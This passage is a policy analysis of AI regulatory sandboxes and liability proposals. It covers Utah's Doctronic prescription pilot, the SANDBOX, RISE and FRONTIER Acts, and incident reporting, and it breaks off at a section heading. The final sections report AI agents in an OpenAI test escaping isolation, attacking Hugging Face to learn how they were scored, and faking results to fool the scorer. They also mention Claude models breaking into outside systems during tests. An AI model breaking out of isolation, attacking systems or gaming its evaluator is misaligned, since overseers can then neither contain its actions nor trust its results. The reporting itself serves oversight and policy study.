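Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, released in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91%. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

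The 97% figure favors the software, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. In about 3% of cases, neither doctor approved the renewal on the information the software had gathered, though those cases were not necessarily dangerous. Doctors also thought 31% of the software's refusals were unnecessary.

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, and the sample was small, but the state has started an independent review. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, clinicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is fair because even good doctors differ over routine cases. But agreement does not prove the software is safe, because a doctor who sees only the information it collected may approve a renewal without knowing about a symptom it failed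 to ask about.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

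After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors checked renewals before patients got them, so the results provide little evidence of how the software would perform alone. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the software to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the earlier reviews would be weaker evidence about the adjusted version.

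### The medical board's objection

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also expressed concern about the pilot and urged the board to advocate for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The state kept the pilot running and set up a working group with the board.

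The state also changed the pilot's terms. The pilot was originally to move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs has to reach 250 separately, and the office still has to approve the move. The state removed two drugs from the list of about 190: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills that can be habit-forming, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. It also tightened record-keeping rules and had the company clarify liability in its terms for patients.

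These changes support the case for a revocable agreement, since Utah could make them within months and without new legislation. They also suggest that the state should have consulted the board before the launch, when its members might have questioned the drug list. New proposals now go through clinical reviewers and the working group first. A March 2026 analysis in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarized in TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, found meaningful guardrails but limited evidence from before deployment and unresolved questions about accountability.

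Utah cannot waive federal law, although the proposed SANDBOX Act would create a way to get federal waivers. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA staying out, and a new administration could change that.

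### Stricter tests for later pilots

Doctronic's original contract listed what to measure but set no score for the software to reach. Utah's next agreement on prescription renewals, with Legion Health, set minimum scores. It covers psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's early figures of 91% and 97% would have fallen below the first threshold, assuming both companies count disagreements the same way.

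Three more pilots followed in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, more refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the software may eventually provide treatment without a human reviewing it first.

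The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, is riskier than a refill because the software diagnoses the patient and chooses a drug. Two doctors must approve every prescription at first. To advance, the software needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block or escalate the request. The agreement threshold is lower than Legion's even though the task is harder. That may be reasonable, since doctors can disagree about a first treatment without either being wrong, and the hard stops test more directly for mistakes likely to injure someone.

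Companies in these pilots must also report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which every prescription returns to human review. California let Cruise expand across San Francisco without requiring it to meet a specific crash rate, whereas Utah's newer agreements make each stage depend on the results of the previous stage. Those results, though, measure doctors' opinions more than patients' health.

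### A sandbox that could become a license

In November 2026 the office published a draft bill on clinical AI. The bill would let software act before a clinician's review only under a mitigation agreement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Checking a sample of the software's decisions would not count as meaningful review, so Doctronic's software would need an agreement even in its final phase.

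No agreement could waive malpractice liability. Anyone who controlled such a system, including its developer, would be liable as a health care provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. Congress did almost the opposite in 1957, when it protected nuclear suppliers from having to pay damages for accidents.

The bill would also change the purpose of Utah's sandbox. An agreement now gives a company a temporary exemption from a rule, but under the bill it would be the only legal way to offer these products. Because agreements can currently last three years at most, a company whose software performed well would eventually have to switch it off unless the legislature allowed longer terms or created a permanent license.

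The office would also have more work. When it presented its slides to the medical board, it had about 40 new pilot proposals to evaluate and asked the board for help.

### The Texas program

Texas's sandbox law, passed in 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a state license or registration. The Department of Information Resources, which runs the state's computer systems, can extend a test for "good cause", and the law does not limit the number or length of extensions.

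The department and any agency that would normally regulate the product must approve the application. The company has to describe its system, assess the possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, explain how it would deal with harm, and prove that it complies with federal AI law. During the test, the attorney general cannot charge the company with breaking a waived law, and state agencies cannot fine it or suspend its license for doing so.

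The statute does not list which laws the state may waive, but it bars the state from waiving the core duties and bans in its new AI act. Bloomberg Law's *New AI Risk Guardrails for Companies Emerging With Texas Law* (2026) says the act forbids intentional discrimination in employment, AI designed to incite self-harm, and social scoring by government. Federal law still applies.

The sandbox chapter is less clear about private lawsuits. It restricts only the state's enforcement, which suggests that an injured person could still sue, but unlike Utah's contracts, it does not say so explicitly. It also does not require participants to carry insurance.

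Companies must report every quarter on their systems' performance, their efforts to reduce risks, and feedback from consumers. The statute does not specifically require them to count injuries or users, so the department would have to ask for both to calculate a rate of harm. An agency can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk. The department must report to the legislature each year on the number of participants and their overall performance, but must keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential.

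Texas had made little visible progress on its AI sandbox program by the summer of 2026. GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies* reports that the state had not yet appointed the advisory council that the Department of Information Resources (DIR) is supposed to consult in creating the program. The six agencies had joined a separate sandbox for government, and the article names no private participant.

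### Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would temporarily relax selected rules so companies could test AI in areas such as health care and transport. It would go further than the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, which cannot waive national law. The call for evidence ran until January 2026, when the lab was still a proposal.

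### Counting the results

| Program | Known participants | Known results | Known withdrawals of permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 12 systems in Spain | Compliance guides from Spain's pilot | None |
| Utah | At least seven companies | Five months of data on Doctronic | None, though Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list |
| Texas | No private company named by summer 2026 | None | None |
| Britain | None, because the lab was a proposal | None | None |

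Completed tests are hard to count. The first terms for ElizaChat and Dentacor should have ended by now, but an agreement can expire before the evaluation is finished. Nobody can yet use these programs to estimate how often AI products harm people under relaxed rules, or whether companies in a sandbox do better than those outside it. The absence of withdrawals is weak evidence of safety because there are so few participants and doctors were still checking every renewal in the best-documented pilot.

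Doctronic's final report should help, since the contract requires it to cover harm, complaints and legal action. The pilot's first 12 months ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic described it as still running on December 1, so Utah has presumably extended it. If the extension lasts a full year, the report will not be due until November 2027.

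## Proposed waivers and liability shields for AI in the United States

Utah and Texas can waive only their own rules, so a company in a state AI sandbox must still satisfy federal regulators. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when their products mislead doctors, lawyers and other professionals. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Members of Congress had also drafted bills that would override state AI laws or change who can be sued.

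### An application under the SANDBOX Act

A lender that turns someone down has to explain why, which is difficult if nobody fully understands how an AI model reached the decision. Kraus (2026) reports in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the White House to relax this requirement. A bill, the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), shows how a lender could seek a waiver.

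The lender would apply to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a White House office that advises the president. It would name each rule it wanted waived, list the reasonably foreseeable risks, and explain how it would reduce them and why the benefits outweighed them. Those benefits could include gains for consumers, new jobs, AI innovation and the company's own efficiency. The lender would not need an operating record. Companies could offer products only "on a limited basis", but the bill sets no maximum number of customers.

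Applicants have to cover risks to health and safety, risks of economic damage, and risks of unfair or deceptive practices. The definitions are narrow. Economic damage means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which a wrongly refused loan does not cause. A health and safety risk has to be "likely" to cause harm, so a company could argue that a small chance of killing many people doesn't count.

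OSTP would have 14 days to send the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency would have 90 days to decide, could extend that once by 30 days, and would have to consult companies and technical experts. To refuse, it would have to explain in writing what harm the waiver could cause, how likely that harm was, and why partial approval or a revised application would not solve the problem. If the agency missed its deadline, OSTP's director would presume it had no objection and could go ahead.

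If the agency refused a waiver, the company could appeal to the director, who would have 60 days to decide and could overrule the agency. The waiver would take effect once the company signed an agreement with the director and the agency. Even if the agency first refused, a company could have its agreement in about seven months, plus the time it took to write the appeal. By comparison, NHTSA took 11 months to grant Zoox's exemption.

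### Approval by silence and the White House override

The 90-day deadline addresses the real problem of agency delay. NHTSA never ruled on either of GM's petitions for cars without steering wheels. But an agency might miss the deadline only because it was short of staff, and then nobody with experience enforcing the rule would have judged the risk. Congress could instead let a company ask a court to order a decision, which would put pressure on the agency without treating a missed deadline as approval.

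The power to overrule agencies is more contentious. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* argues that companies need room to launch products without "outdated or inflexible federal rules" holding them back, and says OSTP would coordinate the review across agencies. This would help a company whose product falls under several regulators. An agency may also defend its own rules out of habit, so some kind of appeal is reasonable.

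In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objects that the White House could grant individual businesses nearly limitless exemptions as political favors. He also expects little transparency or oversight. The bill requires an annual report to Congress that names every company with a waiver and includes all related materials, so any favors would not be secret. But the bill's list of decisions that courts can review does not clearly include the director's decision to overrule an agency.

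OSTP is also a poor choice of judge because it does not enforce rules on lending, cars or medicine, and the bill defines the program's purpose only in terms of AI development, jobs and economic opportunity.

The director could apply for a waiver without waiting for a company to ask. Kraus points out that if the agency refused, the director could appeal and then rule on that appeal. Once a waiver was granted, any company could apply to use it by signing an agreement. This would make an individual exemption close to a general rule, without the public comment that a new rule normally requires.

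### Ten years of waivers

Under the bill, a waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. That is far longer than anyone needs to pilot a product, according to an opposition letter published by the screenwriters' union (WGA, 2025). The director would have to renew a waiver unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was violating its agreement. Ten years might be reasonable if each renewal depended on good results instead.

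The reporting terms are better. A company would have to report any harm to a consumer's health or safety within 72 hours of the incident. It would also file three reports during the first two years, covering the number of customers, any harmful incidents and any unexpected risks. OSTP could use the incident reports and customer counts to calculate a rate of harm, which the FAA could not do from much of its drone data. But the 72 hours start at the incident, so a company that learned of an injury a week later would already have missed the deadline.

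The bill could make it hard to stop a dangerous product quickly. The director can revoke a waiver if the company violates its agreement, but must first give the company 30 days to correct the problem. The bill provides no separate power to suspend a product that follows the agreement but turns out to be more harmful than expected. By contrast, NHTSA can order every Zoox robotaxi off the road if it identifies an imminent danger. An agency could ask for a similar term in the company's agreement, but the bill does not require one.

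### What the act cannot waive

OSTP could not waive federal statutes or state laws, and consumers would keep their rights to sue for actual damages or a court order. At a hearing on the day the bill was introduced, Cruz said that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that participants "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else", according to Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen disagreed, saying that technology companies would be allowed to override laws they did not want to follow.

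The bill would reach further than Cruz says, but not as far as Public Citizen says. Many statutes have little effect until an agency writes rules under them, and OSTP could waive those rules even where Congress had ordered the agency to write them. Congress requires federal safety standards for cars, for example, but NHTSA's rules determine how well the brakes must work. A lender would gain less from a waiver, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. OSTP could waive only the more detailed rules about what that statement must contain.

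The bill's protection for lawsuits is also weaker than it looks. Injured people often use a company's violation of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, but a company with a waiver could reply that the rule did not apply to it. The bill does not expressly preserve claims for punitive damages.

### The fast route to repeal

Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend because companies had operated safely without them. Congress could then vote on the list under special procedures. A House committee would have ten legislative days to act before it lost control of the measure, and senators could not filibuster.

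Using a trial to decide whether to keep a rule is sensible, and Utah says this is the purpose of its own agreements. But the bill does not define "safely" or set a minimum number of customers. If no harm appeared in a trial with 1,000 people, a rule's opponents could call the rule unnecessary, even though a trial that small could easily miss a rare harm. The director must also list any rule that should be repealed "for any reason", which seems to include rules that no company has tested operating without.

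The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. The bill's definitions support that concern, because a product qualifies if any part of it uses AI, and the waived rule need not be about AI. Kraus makes the narrower criticism that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none, and that the bill allows Congress to amend old rules but does not encourage it to choose that over repeal.

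The SANDBOX Act had no cosponsors by June 2026, according to AIP's *SANDBOX Act of 2025*. A related proposal has appeared in the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency markets bill. Civil rights, labor and consumer groups urged the Senate to remove the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

### Immunity under the RISE Act

U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would shield AI developers from lawsuits rather than exempt them from rules. A developer would be immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client. Such a professional has a license, owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment. Someone at home who asked a chatbot about a lump would keep every claim against the developer. A patient whose prescription Doctronic's software renewed without a doctor's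 involvement probably would too.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before release:

- A model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards.
- A model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including any hidden prompts and the guidance for people who rated its answers during training.

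The developer could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety from the specification if it gave a written reason. It would also have to tell professionals clearly about the product's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

These conditions are useful, and few developers publish all of this information voluntarily. But none of them sets a standard for the product's accuracy, so a mediocre product would qualify if its maker described it properly. The model card only has to be as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, which would not help much if the whole industry tested its products poorly.

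The immunity would cover ordinary carelessness but not recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The bill's definition of an error includes false output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm", which is roughly the kind of mistake negligence law is meant to address.

The findings in Lummis's bill justify this on the grounds that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting helpful tools, and that professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use. A doctor, unlike the developer, can examine the patient and order another test. The opposing argument is that only the developer can find and fix a flaw that affects thousands of doctors at once, and that the bill would weaken the developer's financial incentive to look for one.

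### A doctor misled by a diagnostic model

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI model to check chest scans. The model usually performs well but often misses tumors in patients with scarring from earlier surgery. It misses a tumor in one of these patients, the radiologist agrees with the model, and the delayed diagnosis causes $2 million in harm, counting medical bills, lost income and suffering.

If the developer had disclosed the weakness, it would be immune, and the patient would have to sue the radiologist for malpractice and prove that a competent radiologist would have found the tumor or distrusted the model. The radiologist might be unable to pay damages beyond the $1 million of insurance, and some states limit malpractice damages anyway. The radiologist probably could not make the developer contribute, because the immunity covers any state-law claim over the error. If the radiologist had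 acted reasonably, the patient would probably recover nothing from either of them.

A developer that discovered the weakness after release would have 30 days to update its documents, as it would after deploying a new version. If it learned of the problem on March 1, it would have until March 31. It would normally still be immune for a tumor the model missed on March 20, even if it had told nobody, unless its silence was reckless. It would lose its immunity for a tumor missed on April 10 only if its failure to update the documents had caused the harm, for example because a radiologist who had been warned would have asked a colleague to look. Even then, the patient would have to prove that the developer was negligent or its product defective.

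A month is a long time to wait for a warning if hospitals use the model every day. Congress could easily fix this by requiring a prompt warning to users and allowing 30 days for the formal documents. It is harder to decide whether patients should bear the loss when nobody was reckless. Lummis could have paired the immunity with a compensation fund, as Congress did for nuclear accidents, but the bill does not include one.

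### Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor

People who favor light regulation of AI often cite the early internet. In a 2024 op-ed that Kraus quotes, Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm credited a "hands-off approach" in the 1990s with extraordinary economic growth. That approach included Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

Under Section 230, a website is not treated as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else supplied. Congress passed it in response to a 1995 New York ruling that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all.

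Courts soon read Section 230's immunity broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number, for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received many angry calls and death threats, and complained to the company. A federal appeals court held that America Online was immune even after it knew about the posts. Other courts followed, and some later applied the immunity to complaints about a service's design. In 2019, another appeals court threw out most of a man's claims against the dating app Grindr. His former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home and workplace, and he accused Grindr of lacking safeguards.

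Some courts have come to allow more claims about product design, but Congress did not significantly narrow Section 230 until 2018, when it removed immunity for some sex-trafficking claims. The law had no sunset clause and did not require companies to report anything in exchange for immunity.

Two years after Section 230, Congress took a different approach in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields websites from copyright liability for material their users post only if they register an agent for complaints, remove infringing material after notice and adopt a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Courts have enforced these conditions. In 2018 an appeals court held that the internet provider Cox had lost its protection because it had not seriously carried out its policy on repeat infringers. One fault of the system is that websites sometimes remove lawful material to be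 safe.

The RISE Act resembles the copyright law more than it does Section 230, because developers would have to meet ongoing conditions. A patient could also still sue the doctor, who is easy to identify and usually insured, unlike the anonymous person who harassed Zeran. But a website that receives a copyright notice has to remove the material, whereas a developer that finds a dangerous flaw would only have to disclose it. Damages also compensate copyright owners more fully than injured patients, because copyright owners mostly lose money.

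Section 230 is a weak precedent for protecting AI developers because it covers material that other people supply, while a diagnostic model's answer comes from the developer's own product. The comparison is stronger on scale, since neither a website nor an AI developer can check every item before a user sees it. Section 230 offers hardly any support for the SANDBOX Act, which does not block most private lawsuits.

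The economic argument is also hard to test. Internet companies grew quickly after 1996, but Kraus notes that the government was meanwhile suing Microsoft under antitrust law and imposing privacy rules for children. Most of the major European technology laws that Cruz contrasts with the American approach came after American companies had become dominant.

### California's SB 813

SB 813, a California bill that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI developers. In its early form, the bill gave certified developers a legal defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage caused by their AI.

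Certification is a stronger condition than disclosure because an outside party has to judge the developer's precautions. Specialist certifiers could also update their standards faster than a legislature. The main weakness is that certifiers might compete for developers' business by being lenient, and every developer they passed would gain protection in court. Nobody yet had enough evidence to know which precautions prevent serious AI harm, so even a strict certifier could have chosen the wrong ones.

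The legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025. The following year, Illinois lawmakers required outside review in the form of independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies as the main difference between their bill and the laws in California and New York.

### The FRONTIER Act's shield for verifiers

The main House bill on AI safety also uses private reviewers, but it gives the protection to the reviewer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act.

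*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. Congress, would require the largest AI developers to hire a federally licensed organization to assess how well they were controlling catastrophic risks. If a catastrophe happened anyway, only people who suffered serious physical injury and the families of those who died could sue that organization for its part in it, and only for willful misconduct in federal court. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and would automatically lose if the organization had met its legal obligations.

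Under the bill, if a verifier carelessly missed a flaw and an AI system then carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property but hurt no one, the owners could recover nothing from the verifier. The same would be true if the verifier had acted willfully. The owners could still sue the developer, whose liability the bill does not cap.

Without the shield, there might be no verifiers to hire, because a small auditing firm could not insure itself against a loss of that size. But the developer chooses and hires its own verifier, and fear of a lawsuit would help keep the verifier independent. The bill relies instead on licensing and an annual government report on verifiers' independence. Capping liability at several times the verifier's fees would preserve more of the incentive to be careful.

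### Overriding state AI laws

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the June draft would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. States could have kept their laws on how people use AI and, according to an FAQ from Trahan's office, product liability claims would also have remained available.

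The FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office says the Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Federal duties on the same subjects would apply instead, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. This is much easier to defend than the proposal Congress considered in 2025 to ban enforcement of certain state AI laws for ten years.

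The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This argument is persuasive for audits, since a developer trains one model for the whole country and gains little from fifty versions of the same inspection. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

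ARI also objects that the FRONTIER Act's override has no sunset clause. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years if Congress did nothing, but under the FRONTIER Act they would have to persuade Congress to give them back. A sunset clause would not guarantee a real review, since Congress could keep extending the override, as it did seven times with the ban on spaceflight safety rules.

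### Other drafts in the fall of 2026

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies. That duty could make it easier to hold a developer liable for carelessness, depending on who could enforce it.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

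In contrast to the RISE Act, a House Democrat's draft that month was meant to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

| Proposal | State AI laws | Liability | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (June 2025) | Overrides state-law claims against shielded developers | Immunity for errors in professional use | In a Senate committee |
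| SANDBOX Act (September 2025) | No override | Consumers can still sue for actual damages | In a Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Product liability kept, verifiers shielded | Discussion draft, partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Permanent override on three subjects | Licensed verifiers shielded | In House committees |
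| Senate negotiators' draft (September 2026) | Override | New duty of care | Draft |
| Anthropic's bill (October 2026) | Override of some laws | Not reported | Draft, with changes promised |
| House Democratic draft (October 2026) | Not reported | Easier to sue developers | Draft |

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three sponsors from each party.

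## Whether AI has an operating record

The SANDBOX Act would let the White House recommend repealing a rule because companies had operated safely without it. To judge whether they had, the White House would need an operating record for AI products.

### The case that AI already has one

More than a billion people use AI, and OpenAI has offered ChatGPT to the public since November 2022. If ordinary use seriously injured one in 100,000 of them each year, that would be more than 10,000 people. Doctors, journalists and courts would probably have noticed that many injuries if they were sudden and obvious.

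Developers can also record how AI is used in more detail than the FAA recorded drone flights, because software can log every exchange. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Evaluators already treat experience as evidence. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anyone's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says the reviewers would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also argues partly from experience with earlier models.

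### The case that it does not

Those billion people have used many successive models, and developers replace each one within months. The uses also vary far more than car journeys do, so millions of hours of help with homework show almost nothing about how a model answers questions about heart medication.

Many harms go unrecorded. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and gets sicker may blame the illness, and so may the doctor. OpenAI and Anthropic have published research on what people use their chatbots for, but no developer appears to regularly publish both how often people use its chatbot for each purpose and how many harms resulted.

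An incident rate depends heavily on its denominator. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three break-ins into other organizations' systems, or one per 47,000 transcripts. When it searched 481 million transcripts, it found four, or one per 120 million. The lower rate is nearly meaningless as a measure of risk, because most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything.

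AI's long public use is decent evidence that immediate, visible injuries are rare. The argument that AI lacks an operating record is stronger for slower or less obvious harms, and for any particular use.

### A record for prescription renewal

A narrow use is much easier to measure. The table compares what a record for prescription renewal would need with what Utah's pilot with Doctronic provides.

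| Element | What the record would need | What the pilot provides |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Months of treatment renewed, by drug | Monthly counts of approvals and refusals, reported to the state |
| Harm | Serious reactions and interrupted treatment, from hospital and pharmacy records | Harm that the company learns about |
| Human baseline | The same outcomes for similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs | How often doctors agree with the software |
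| Model updates | A version number on every decision, and a rule for how much earlier evidence still counts | No known rule for carrying evidence over |

Months of treatment are a better unit than renewals because a 90-day supply exposes a patient to a mistake for three times as long as a 30-day supply. The definition of harm should include wrongly refused renewals, since a patient who runs out of blood-pressure medicine can have a stroke. Insurance claims already link many prescriptions to later hospital visits, so a state could use them to find some of the patients who never complain to the company.

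The human baseline is probably the hardest part of an operating record to establish. Waymo's researchers could start from police crash reports, but nobody routinely counts the injuries that follow when a doctor carelessly renews a prescription.

Frequent updates could prevent the software from ever completing a record. Suppose doctors' renewals cause a serious, preventable injury once in 10,000 times. By the failure-free formula, the software would need about 30,000 renewals without such an injury to show that it was no worse. That would take ten months at 3,000 renewals a month, but a company that changed its model every three months would have only 9,000 renewals from each version. A workable rule might have the company run each new version on a fixed set of past cases and have doctors examine every decision that changed. The regulator could keep more of the old record when the changes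 were fewer and less harmful.

### What developers have to report

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

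The law covers few kinds of event. One is death or injury that results from a loss of control over a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with it. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A single patient's death from a chatbot's bad advice would not normally be covered.

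The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must produce an annual summary that anonymizes and combines the details, so outsiders may not learn which model was involved. A developer that fails to report can owe up to $1 million per violation.

The EU's AI Act uses a wider definition. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can be one death, serious harm to one person's health, major damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

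Both laws should help governments respond to a disaster, but neither requires developers to report how often people use a model for each purpose, so regulators could not calculate a rate of harm.

### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects news stories and other accounts of harm that people submit. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar monitor that gathers news reports automatically. These databases can show that a type of failure has happened, so a company can check whether a product it is designing would fail in the same way.

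Incident counts can't show whether AI is getting safer. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. Incidents per user may have fallen, or journalists may have become less likely to report ordinary incidents. Because the database is built largely from news, it includes few harms that victims keep private. The total also combines very different harms, from faked videos to car crashes.

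### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, were supposed to be isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed only one or two agents were responsible.

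The larger number comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the researchers work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and substantially revised their findings after receiving a fuller set of nearly 1,200.

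OpenAI chose the dates that independent firms could examine when they investigated the AI attack on Hugging Face. It also supplied the data and could redact anything that was not public. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after the agreed period. OpenAI published its own report the same day as the firms published theirs, but Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed everything.

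After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the NTSB decided what to investigate and had the power to subpoena records. Wijk and colleagues had neither power. Their report is much better evidence than a company's summary of its own failure, but OpenAI still determined which questions they could answer.

Agents had also faked commands or results in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were small experiments meant to fool the test's automated scorer, not people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on an OpenAI model to read most of the material, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

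It is unclear whether California's law would require a report of such an attack if nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. The category for deceiving a developer comes closest to covering it, but a company could argue that its agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than the developer, or that they had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

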